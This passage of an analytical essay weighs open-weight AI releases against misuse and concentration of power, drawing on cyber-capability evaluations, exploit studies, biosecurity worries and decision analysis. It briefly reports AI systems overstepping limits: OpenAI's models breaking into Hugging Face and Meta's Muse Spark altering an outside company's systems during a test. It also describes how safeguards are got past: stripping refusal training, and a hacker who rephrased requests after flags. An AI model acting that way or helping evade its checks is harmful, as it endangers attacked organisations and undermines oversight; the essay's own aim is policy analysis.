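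Beijing might do so fairly soon. In July, Uren relayed reports that it was considering export restrictions on new open-weight models, and doubted that a government so concerned with control would stay comfortable with powerful models whose safeguards anyone could remove. He also quoted Z.ai's director of product, who said in November 2025 that the company needed to be open "right now" for people to use its models. That reason for openness weakens as the models become established. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, so if Beijing has imposed any restrictions, they didn't stop that release.

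A country can use Chinese weights without replacing its dependence on America with dependence on China. It can keep buying from American companies and hold a Chinese model in reserve, or use an American open model such as Amazon's Ergo. It is then in trouble only if both governments turn against it, or if it has let its staff forget how to use the alternative. It does become dependent on China if it adopts the Chinese model together with a Chinese cloud service and stops maintaining anything else.

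### When repressive governments download the weights

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*, calls open models the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism. Open models do give dissidents an important advantage, because they can run a small model on a laptop without leaving a company any records for the police to demand, although the police can download the same model.

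A security ministry that scanned ten million private messages a day, each about 100 tokens long, would process a billion tokens daily. At the average prices Nagle and Yue found in 2025, this would cost about $230 a day with open models and $1,860 with closed ones. Any government can afford either, but with a closed model, the provider might notice and cut the ministry off.

A repressive government has access to people's messages and phone records and the power to arrest them, so an open model may well be more useful to it than to activists. Activists would gain most from work that doesn't need such powers, such as translating documents or securing their own computers. China's security services hardly need foreign open models, since Chinese companies already build strong ones. Open weights make more difference to repressive governments that couldn't build a good model themselves.

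Chip controls would do little to limit this kind of surveillance. A billion tokens a day is fewer than 12,000 a second, which a few servers could process with a modest model. Controls are much better at limiting the training of new frontier models, and the US government tightened them for that purpose in November.

### How chip controls concentrate AI

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries, particularly in South-East Asia. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to stop this. The rule requires a licence for chips in any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final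 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Moonshot could use that many chips to serve K3 to customers, but a frontier developer needs far more for training.

The rule also cancelled a planned Biden-era export control on certain model weights. For now, the US government has chosen to control chips instead.

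This could still reduce the supply of open weights. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to twelve or more. Suppose each new Moonshot model is three months behind the closed frontier at release, and no other company releases better open weights. Doubling the time between releases would raise the average lag of the best open model from six months to nine. A rule meant to restrain the Chinese state would also weaken one of the main checks on closed American companies.

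The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Malaysia's government could download every open model and still end up running them on machines whose owner must obey orders from Washington, as Anthropic did in June. Anyone who supports both open weights and strict chip controls is asking for models to spread widely while most of the machines that run them stay under American control.

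## Misuse of models that anyone can download

Open weights would let a Malaysian hospital keep working if the US government cut off its AI supplier, but they also let criminals use AI that no supplier can shut down. If many people hold similar models, some will use them to attack others. Whether open weights keep power balanced therefore depends partly on whether they help defenders as much as attackers.

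### Why safeguards are weaker on open models

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse in what users send and what the model returns. It can also monitor accounts over time, ban customers, fix a safeguard when someone finds a way around it, and withdraw the model.

Refusal training is the only safeguard stored in the weights. The others run on the company's machines, so a downloader doesn't get them. Users can often undo refusal training easily once they have the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A company that hosts an open model can add its own filters, but a user they block can switch to another host or run the model unmonitored on private chips.

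Safeguards on recent open models were easy to bypass in tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals with almost no effort. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never defeated Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and knows its own defences better than anyone, so Claude's result deserves some caution.

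Closed models' safeguards fail too. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of modest skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions they flagged ten violations, and each time he toned down his wording and carried on. Uren concludes that criminal hacking and legitimate security work look the same to anyone who doesn't know the user's intent.

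That case narrows the difference between open and closed models but doesn't remove it. Each of the ten flags gave the providers a chance to examine the hacker's account and close it, which they wouldn't have had if the hacker had used a downloaded model.

### Marginal risk

The harm that a release causes depends on what criminals could have done without it. Kapoor and colleagues call the difference marginal risk, and propose six steps for assessing it:

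1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps by using open models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

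Suppose criminals carry out 130 successful attacks a year with the tools they already have, including closed models. A new open model would raise that to 150, but defenders using the same model would stop 30 of them. The release would reduce successful attacks to 120, even though it also helped criminals.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. In their own assessments, they judged that open models added little to the risk of criminals finding software flaws, because automated tools for this had existed for years and the researchers knew of no case of criminals using an open model for it. They found that open models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular victims, and many such models could run on a phone.

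They based their conclusion about software flaws on the explicit assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The evidence from 2026 casts doubt on those assumptions.

The estimated risk of releasing an open model also depends on the baseline. An assessor who compared each release only with the previous one might approve twenty in a row because each added little. But if each release made attacks 5% more frequent, the twenty together would make them about 2.7 times as frequent.

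### How well open models can hack

AISI tested open and closed models on 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, such as finding flaws in websites or working out what a program does. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models.

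AISI also runs longer tests on simulated computer networks. In one, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such networks. Overall, AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months.

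The lag also varies by skill. Uren cites an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in late January 2026. On structured security tasks, the model was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both less than three months older, but it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Open models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' list prices, one full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A budget of $1,000 would buy 11 attempts with Opus and 840 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network, so more attempts might not have led to a successful attack, but low prices let an attacker try many more targets.

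AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the model's weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and measured how far they got towards exploiting each one. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

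On the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in either test.

Even a one-in-ten success rate may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying, although a real company might notice the failed attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, didn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a planted route to the target. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone has given it initial access.

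The comparison with American models may also understate K3's usefulness to criminals. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, but anyone who downloads K3 gets much the same model the testers used.

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks because of the risk of misuse, while it tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. It scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at exploiting them.

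Barry's estimate that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months in hacking is based on GLM-5.3, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It comes from an Epoch AI index of about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can construct attacks, so finding flaws counts for less. The estimate is consistent with AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. It also implies that GLM-5.3 was still behind Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic announced in April, although both can build complete attacks without human help, as Fasano and colleagues point out.

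### Turning security fixes into attacks

Benchmarks don't show whether an unsophisticated criminal could do real damage with an open model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes fixes to the browser's code before it sends them to users. Until users get a fix, an attacker can study it, work out the flaw it corrects, and use that flaw to attack them.

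The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each Firefox version, using only information that was public when that version came out. It produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

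The $1,000 figure excludes most of what they spent to get that far. They spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, or more than $16,000 for each version they attacked. But much of that went toward building a realistic test environment, and a criminal who obtained the finished setup from someone else wouldn't have to pay to build it.

Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on another, previously unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

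In Kapoor's framework, this is much better evidence of marginal risk than a benchmark score. Skilled people and anyone with access to the best restricted models could already attack users in the interval before a fix arrived. GLM-5.3 let people without that skill or access do the same. Defenders can shorten the interval, and both browsers now ship updates every week. But a fix that becomes public just after one update could still wait almost seven days for the next, while GLM-5.3 needed as little as half a day.

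### The rise in attacks since September

In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's limits. These discussions are evidence of interest, but not of successful crime. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) noted on 22 September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but there had still been no comparable rise in attacks.

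On 24 November, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about attackers who use AI agents. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were using software, originally designed for testing companies' defences, that directs an AI model through the stages of a break-in. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

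The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the spread of this software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models without the developers' permission, so the warning isn't only about open weights. The NCSC didn't say how many attackers used each source. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights shortly before the rise began, which is consistent with open models having contributed, but the attack software was spreading at the same time.

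Attackers can also switch between the two sources. If open models disappeared, some criminals would buy stolen access from resellers, and if developers shut down the resellers, some would download open models. So removing either source might reduce attacks by less than its share of current use suggests. But developers can track down stolen access and cut it off, which nobody can do with a downloaded model.

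The attackers were exploiting known types of weakness, but they worked faster and more cheaply and searched more thoroughly. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen, and the attack software was easy to detect because it generated so much activity. The added risk is therefore manageable for a well-run bank, but less so for a small clinic that has postponed its updates for years and relied on attackers not looking for its weaknesses.

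### Whether wide access favours defenders

The industry letter of July 2026 argues that defenders need comparable models if attackers have advanced AI, and that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. Zuckerberg similarly writes, in a passage that PPC Land quotes, that widely used open-source systems have proved more secure because more people can find their flaws and upgrade to the latest versions.

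This analogy with open-source software works well for the programs that an AI model helps repair, but badly for the model's own safeguards. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, the maker can send a fix to every user. If a researcher finds that GLM-5.3 helps criminals, Z.ai can publish a safer version, but criminals have no reason to install it.

Defenders do benefit from better models. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a dramatic change within a few months, which the browser's developers attribute to both more capable models and their own improved methods of using them. Those gains came from a closed model with a restricted list of users, so they show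 that good tools help defenders, but not that everyone should have them.

However, a restricted list leaves people out. ORF Middle East points out that only a few hundred approved organisations could use the most capable American hacking models, and that nobody can predict who will be attacked next. Hugging Face was already under attack when it turned to an open model. ORF argues that open models may be the only realistic basis for AI-assisted defence in the near term for most companies and countries.

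Attackers may be able to make better use of the same model than defenders can. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers get a clear signal when something works, so they can automate by trial and error. Defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded, and a mistake may shut down the systems they are protecting. Many defensive actions need a person's approval as a result, which slows defenders down. Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now.

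The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports both sides of this disagreement. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

Both can be right because they describe different defenders. A browser maker with skilled staff can repair a flaw once and protect millions of people, but a hospital has to install the repair on its own machines without interrupting treatment. Wide access to strong models therefore helps the browser maker a great deal, and helps the hospital mainly if it has enough time to install repairs.

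The lag between closed and open models can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use an open model to find them. Suppose a software company needs two months to find and fix its flaws with a restricted closed model, and its customers take another three months to install the fixes. If an equally capable open model appears after seven months, those flaws will already be fixed. If it appears after four, attackers have a month to use them. A hospital that needed nine months in all would be exposed for two months in the first case and five in the second.

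In cybersecurity, open models probably help defenders over the long run, but a sudden release of a much stronger model could favour attackers for months. The letter's claim is most convincing when the most important software makers have had a head start.

### Biological weapons

Amodei doubts that the letter's reasoning applies to biology. In his July post for Anthropic, he worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case. He compares that defence to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. A vaccine maker can use AI to design a candidate faster, but it still has to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine.

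Almost everyone who runs a computer network defends it against cyberattacks. Far fewer organisations develop vaccines or monitor outbreaks, and governments already know who most of them are. A developer could keep a model with strong biological abilities closed, give these organisations access, and reach nearly everyone who needs it. Publishing the weights would add fewer defenders than it would in cybersecurity, and it might add some very dangerous attackers.

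The risk that present models add is harder to estimate. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, Mouton's and Patwardhan's, which found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in getting information for a biological attack. Kapoor and colleagues add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to carry out the work. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so those results are weak evidence about today's models. But Amodei's scenario is a forecast, which he presents as a worry for testers to investigate before release.

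Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology than about hacking. PPC Land quotes him calling for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He says people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades without this becoming a frequent problem, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He writes that the strategy should change if harmful examples emerge.

Waiting for examples of misuse is reasonable with fraud, which happens often enough for people to notice an increase, but it is a poor policy for rare disasters. Suppose a release raised the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic from 0.1% to 1%. Even at 1%, there would be about a 90% chance of ten years passing without one. A decade without a deliberate pandemic would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the release had raised the risk, and the first clear example might kill millions of people.

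The argument that wide access strengthens defence is much weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. It is weaker still for fake sexual images, because the victim gains almost nothing from having the model that produced them. Victims' protection depends mostly on the law and on the platforms that distribute the images.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer that can't control how people use its model can try to limit what the model learns. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves any dangerous knowledge in the weights, where someone who removes the refusals can get at it. If the developer instead leaves dangerous material out of the training data, a user would have to supply the missing knowledge, which takes more data and expertise than removing refusals.

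The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. The filtering doubled the model's failure rate but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous generation. Ament and colleagues thought early results suggested that K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at the kind of attack they had tested.

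Hacking knowledge is probably hard to filter out, because a model that understands programs well enough to write and repair them also understands a lot about how they fail. Filtering also makes the model less useful to people who test their own defences. It may work better for biology, because detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous is more specialised. Most customers would never miss it, though some medical researchers would.

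Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has limits. A determined user could train the model on the missing material, or give it documents containing that material to read while it works. The developer also has to decide what counts as dangerous before training starts, and may miss something. Correcting a mistake could be expensive, since it might mean repeating part of the training.

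Amodei mentions another possibility, modular training, which Anthropic has worked on with the company AE Studio. A modular network is meant to keep some abilities in separable parts, so a developer might publish most of the model and withhold the part with dangerous knowledge. He thinks this research may be promising. AISI thinks that several measures together could meaningfully reduce the risk, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

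### Why a good check on monopoly is also a greater risk

An open model far behind the frontier does little to restrain closed companies or to help criminals do more than they already could, but one close behind does more of both. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that most ideas about AI safety policy assume a few companies control the strongest models, so governments can act through those companies. Advocates of open weights want to end that concentration. Clark expects K3 to bring a boom in new businesses and unforeseeable dangers.

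The conflict is sharpest when a laboratory uses a private model to speed up its own research. In the earlier example of a leader that starts four months ahead and speeds up fivefold, an open release of an equivalent model limits the lead only if it comes within four months. The table adds defenders who need six months to prepare for the new model's hacking abilities:

| Months before the open release | Leader's final lead, in months of progress | Months for which defenders are exposed |
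|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 |
| 6 | 20 | 0 |

The last column applies only if the leader lets defenders use its model from the beginning. If it keeps the model to itself, defenders can't start preparing until the open version arrives, so delaying the open release gives them no protection. Secrecy at the leading laboratory therefore makes later open releases more dangerous, as well as making the laboratory more powerful.

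Price competition conflicts less with safety, because customers don't need an open model to arrive within a month. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier and still gave OpenAI's customers a much cheaper alternative. A delay of several months can preserve most of that benefit while giving software makers time to fix their products.

A delay helps less against biological threats, because several months isn't long enough to prepare. But an open model can compete for translation, office work or programming without information on how to build a pandemic virus, so filtering out that information could reduce the danger with little effect on competition. Developers can't separate dangerous abilities from commercially useful ones as easily when the threat is hacking. Programming is among the work that customers pay closed companies the most for, and an open model good enough to take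 that business away will usually be good at finding ways to break software too.

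## Deciding on a release that cannot be undone

A company that finds a serious danger in a closed model can switch the model off. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a House bill proposed letting the US government shut down or restrict risky models too, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Neither power works well on published weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says have "no undo button". Every download is a complete working copy that runs without contacting the developer, and its owner can copy it at almost no cost. The developer can delete the original files or publish a safer version, but it doesn't know who has the old one and can't change their copies.

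MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a government could still restrict a dangerous model by ordering sites like Hugging Face to remove it and cloud companies to stop running it. This would work better for large models than for small ones. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3. Few criminals own that many, so most would have to find a foreign host, but they could run a small enough model on a laptop. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach offshore hosts, and wants cooperation with China to close that gap.

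### What waiting is worth

Economists studied this kind of choice in the 1970s, using the development of natural land as the irreversible step. If the owner waits, research may show whether the land is worth preserving while it can still be preserved. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by waiting "quasi-option value". It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more before taking it.

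Suppose publishing a model's weights is worth 100 units of value, and delaying publication for testing loses 10. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the model has a hidden danger that would do 1,000 units of harm, and that testing would find it.

- Releasing now is worth 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.
- Testing first is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, because the developer publishes a safe model late and never publishes a dangerous one.

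Testing first has an expected value 35.5 higher than releasing immediately. In 5% of cases, testing prevents a release that would have caused 1,000 in harm and only 90 in benefit, so the information is worth 45.5. The delay reduces that by 10.

If the danger would cause a loss of only 200, releasing now is better, since it is worth 90 and testing first is still worth 85.5. The information from testing is then worth 5.5, less than the value lost through delay. With the other numbers unchanged, the two choices are equal when the danger would cause a loss of 290.

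Fisher and Hanemann (1985) argue in *Quasi-Option Value* that the chance to learn never has a negative value but can be worth less than the benefits the owner gives up by waiting. An irreversible step is therefore sometimes right even when more information is coming. The reasoning also supports a delay only while someone is learning from it. Once the tests are over, waiting another month gives up more benefits and yields no new information, so the value of waiting can't justify keeping open models permanently behind closed ones.

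Some information comes only from taking an irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann's example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. This strengthens the case for taking part of the step, and they ask how large that part must be, since an exploratory well is much smaller than a full oilfield.

Testers can learn a lot about a model's hacking ability in private, but they can't observe what thousands of strangers will do with it. A developer can learn part of that by selling access before it publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with K3 for eleven days. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses a similar choice for firms adopting AI, which can learn from a limited pilot without committing themselves. But a trial keeps the choice open only if the developer is prepared to cancel the release. The trial also doesn't show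 what people would do after removing the safeguards, so the developer has to remove them in its own tests. OpenAI did a version of this before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, when it fine-tuned them to be harmful and then evaluated them.

### When testing misses the danger

The example assumed perfect tests. If testing finds only some dangers, the developer will sometimes publish a dangerous model even after delaying its release to test it. Each such mistake causes 1,000 in harm and brings 90 in benefits, so testing first is worth 85.5 − 45.5 × (the share of dangers that testing misses).

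| Share of dangers that testing finds | Value of testing first | Advantage over releasing now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.5 | 35.5 |
| 80% | 76.4 | 26.4 |
| 50% | 62.8 | 12.8 |
| 22% | 50 | 0 |
| 0% | 40 | −10 |

Fairly poor tests are therefore still worth running when the possible harm is large. If the possible harm is 200, even perfect tests aren't worth the delay, so imperfect ones aren't either.

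False alarms also reduce the value of testing first. If testers wrongly block one safe model in ten, that value falls by another 0.95 × 0.1 × 90, or about 8.6. Advocates of openness have particular reason to worry about this error, because people notice harmful releases but rarely notice the benefits they miss when a model is withheld.

### Monopoly as a second irreversible outcome

The advocates' strongest reply is that waiting can also have irreversible effects. While a developer tests its open model, a company or government with a stronger private model might gain control that no later release could break. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg warns of a single superintelligence that other systems can't check.

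Suppose the delay adds a probability q that one actor locks in control, causing a loss of M. In the first example, testing first is then worth 85.5 − qM, while releasing now is worth 50. Releasing now is better only if qM is greater than 35.5. If the loss from lock-in is 1,000, the same as from the hidden danger, q must exceed 3.55%. If the loss is 10,000, a q of just over 0.36% is enough. If tests find 80% of dangers, the threshold for qM falls to 26.4.

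The probability q is how much this particular delay adds to the chance that someone locks in control, which may be far smaller than the total chance of lock-in. If lock-in has a 10% chance after an immediate release and an 11% chance after a delayed one, q is 1%. It will usually be tiny when similar open models are already available. It could be much larger if the leader is using a private model to speed up its own research and others need the delayed model to keep pace. Even then, they would need enough chips to use it. The formula also treats all delays alike, but if a test leads to the release being cancelled, rivals never get the model, which would probably leave them weaker than a short delay would.

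M shouldn't include ordinary dependence on a few suppliers. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent AI from a handful of firms. That would be harmful, but customers can leave when a better supplier appears, as many left OpenAI for Anthropic. Such dependence is one of the harms of delaying release, and it grows the longer the delay lasts.

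*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models release decisions mathematically and includes irreversible losses from both opening a model and keeping it closed. Keeping a model closed can cause such losses if someone breaches the provider, politicians capture it, or everyone who relies on it loses service at once. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanently controlled access was the best policy in 25.8% of cases when the losses from closure were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 12.7% when they were in the highest quarter. An analysis that counts only the irreversible losses from openness will therefore favour closed models too often.

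### Which of these numbers anyone can estimate

The losses from a delay are the easiest to estimate. A developer knows roughly what it loses in sales and reputation, and customers can work out what they would save with a cheaper model. Testers can try their methods on models with known abilities to estimate how many dangers those methods miss. For hacking, past releases and attacks give some idea of how often a model turns out more dangerous than expected and how much damage could follow. For a pandemic, the possible damage has no obvious upper limit and the probability is mostly guesswork.

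Nobody can measure q or M, because they concern an event that has never happened. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can honestly give values for q that differ a hundredfold. Someone can justify any release by choosing a large enough M, or any ban by imagining a bad enough catastrophe, so it would be inconsistent to accept one kind of guess and dismiss the other as speculation.

Other important quantities are measurable, but nobody has measured them. Commey lists six, including how long well-equipped attackers would need to get a comparable model elsewhere, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many attackers would act only because a public release made it easy. Developers could collect much of this evidence if they recorded what happened after each release.

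### Who decides under each middle course

Several proposals fall between publishing at once and never publishing. Each affects both risks, and each gives somebody the power to decide.

| Proposal | Effect on misuse | Effect on concentration of power | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing of open and closed models | Stops dangers that tests can find | Depends on whether tests also cover models kept in-house | A government or a body it authorises |
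| Company criteria, with a change of course after harm | Limits later releases only | Lets the company go on publishing or stop | The company's board |
| Release after a delay | Gives defenders time | Prolongs the leader's advantage | Usually the developer |
| Access for vetted users | Keeps most criminals out unless a copy leaks | Spreads the model among a chosen group | Whoever vets the users |
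| Opening smaller models only | Adds less danger | Leaves the strongest models in few hands | The developer |

**Mandatory testing.** In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei proposed testing all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and exempting weaker ones. He thinks tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous, and that testing has to be global to work, so China must take part. In September, OpenAI asked Congress to require evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The voluntary US review apparently leaves out open models, which MacCarthy considers a mistake. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 had altered an outside company's systems during a test, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test its successor less rigorously just because Meta planned to publish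 the weights.

The same rule can affect open and closed models differently. A closed model might pass because of filters on the company's servers. People who download an open model don't receive those filters, so a fair test of an open model has to exclude them. More open models would then fail, which reflects a real difference in risk but would also weaken competition with closed companies, including the two that are asking for tests.

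A mandatory test also gives someone the power to block a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating a bill that would give the federal government that power over unsafe models and override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes another plan, from the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. A government that can block dangerous models may be tempted to block inconvenient ones too. China already screens public AI services before launch, and Just Security notes that developers there must meet strict content controls.

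Just Security lists several possible testers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body under government supervision, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. A bill called the Great American AI Act would have CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, oversee a network of approved auditors. A neutral international agency is a third possibility. An industry body could give the largest laboratories influence over their rivals' releases. Having several auditors would make it harder for any one of them to distort the results, but someone would still have to decide what happens to a model that fails.

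In a letter of 16 September published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asks for government standards, independent audits and the right of states to pass stricter laws. It also asks for more examination of models before companies use them internally. This last request matters most for monopoly, because a test required only before release doesn't cover a model that its developer never releases. Congress could limit the regulator's power by publishing the criteria in advance, setting a deadline for each decision and letting developers appeal to a court.

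Zuckerberg's plan to have Meta's directors approve its release criteria gives no one outside the company any new authority. It also divides power inside the company less than it seems to, because he controls most of the shareholder votes.

He also promises to adjust the strategy if biological or chemical harms begin to appear. PPC Land points out that the essay sets no threshold for doing so and describes no monitoring or procedure. Even if it did, a new strategy couldn't recall weights that have already been released. If a company publishes a model every three months and takes seven months to recognise a harm, it will have published two more models by then, and people will keep copies of all three. A company that keeps its models closed can still correct the one that caused the harm.

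Zuckerberg warns against losing "even a month", but he allows that taking longer to reduce new risks may be safer if American laboratories extend their lead by more than a few months. The length of a test would then depend on how far the United States is ahead of China, which may have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

**Release after a delay.** Delaying a public release buys time for tests, and it can also help defenders if they get the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between defenders and attackers. The defender must find a flaw, write, test and ship a fix, then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the published fix, and exploit it. When both sides in this race moved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and defenders were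 hardly better off. Early release to defenders alone worked better than either immediate public release or withholding the AI model from everyone.

The best head start for Mythos Preview was calculated to be about 168 days, reducing attacks by about a fifth. Mozilla reportedly used its early access to that model to fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release. But the 168-day figure isn't a sound basis for policy, because five AI-simulated experts estimated how fast each side could work, and the researchers chose a penalty for delay from the range in which a limited head start is best. Assuming one flaw to fix instead of two also halved the best head start.

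Landolt and colleagues also assume that attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere during the delay. Commey drops that assumption. Suppose defenders complete their protection at an average rate of μ times a year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years. The chance that a defender finishes in time is then μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). If defenders need five months on average and attackers thirteen, a one-year head start gives a defender about a 70% chance of finishing in time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, the chance is only 11%, and a longer head start would not raise it by much.

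Withholding a model may delay defenders more than attackers. Well-funded attackers can steal weights, distill a closed model or buy access from resellers, while a small hospital probably can't. Suppose that 86% of skilled attackers but only 39% of defenders would find a substitute within a year. An immediate release would then equip the 14% of those attackers and 61% of defenders who would otherwise still lack one after that year. But Commey warns that the attackers could still gain more overall if the model were five times as useful to each of them as to each defender. Commey also warns that unskilled attackers, who have few substitutes, would get almost the full benefit of a release.

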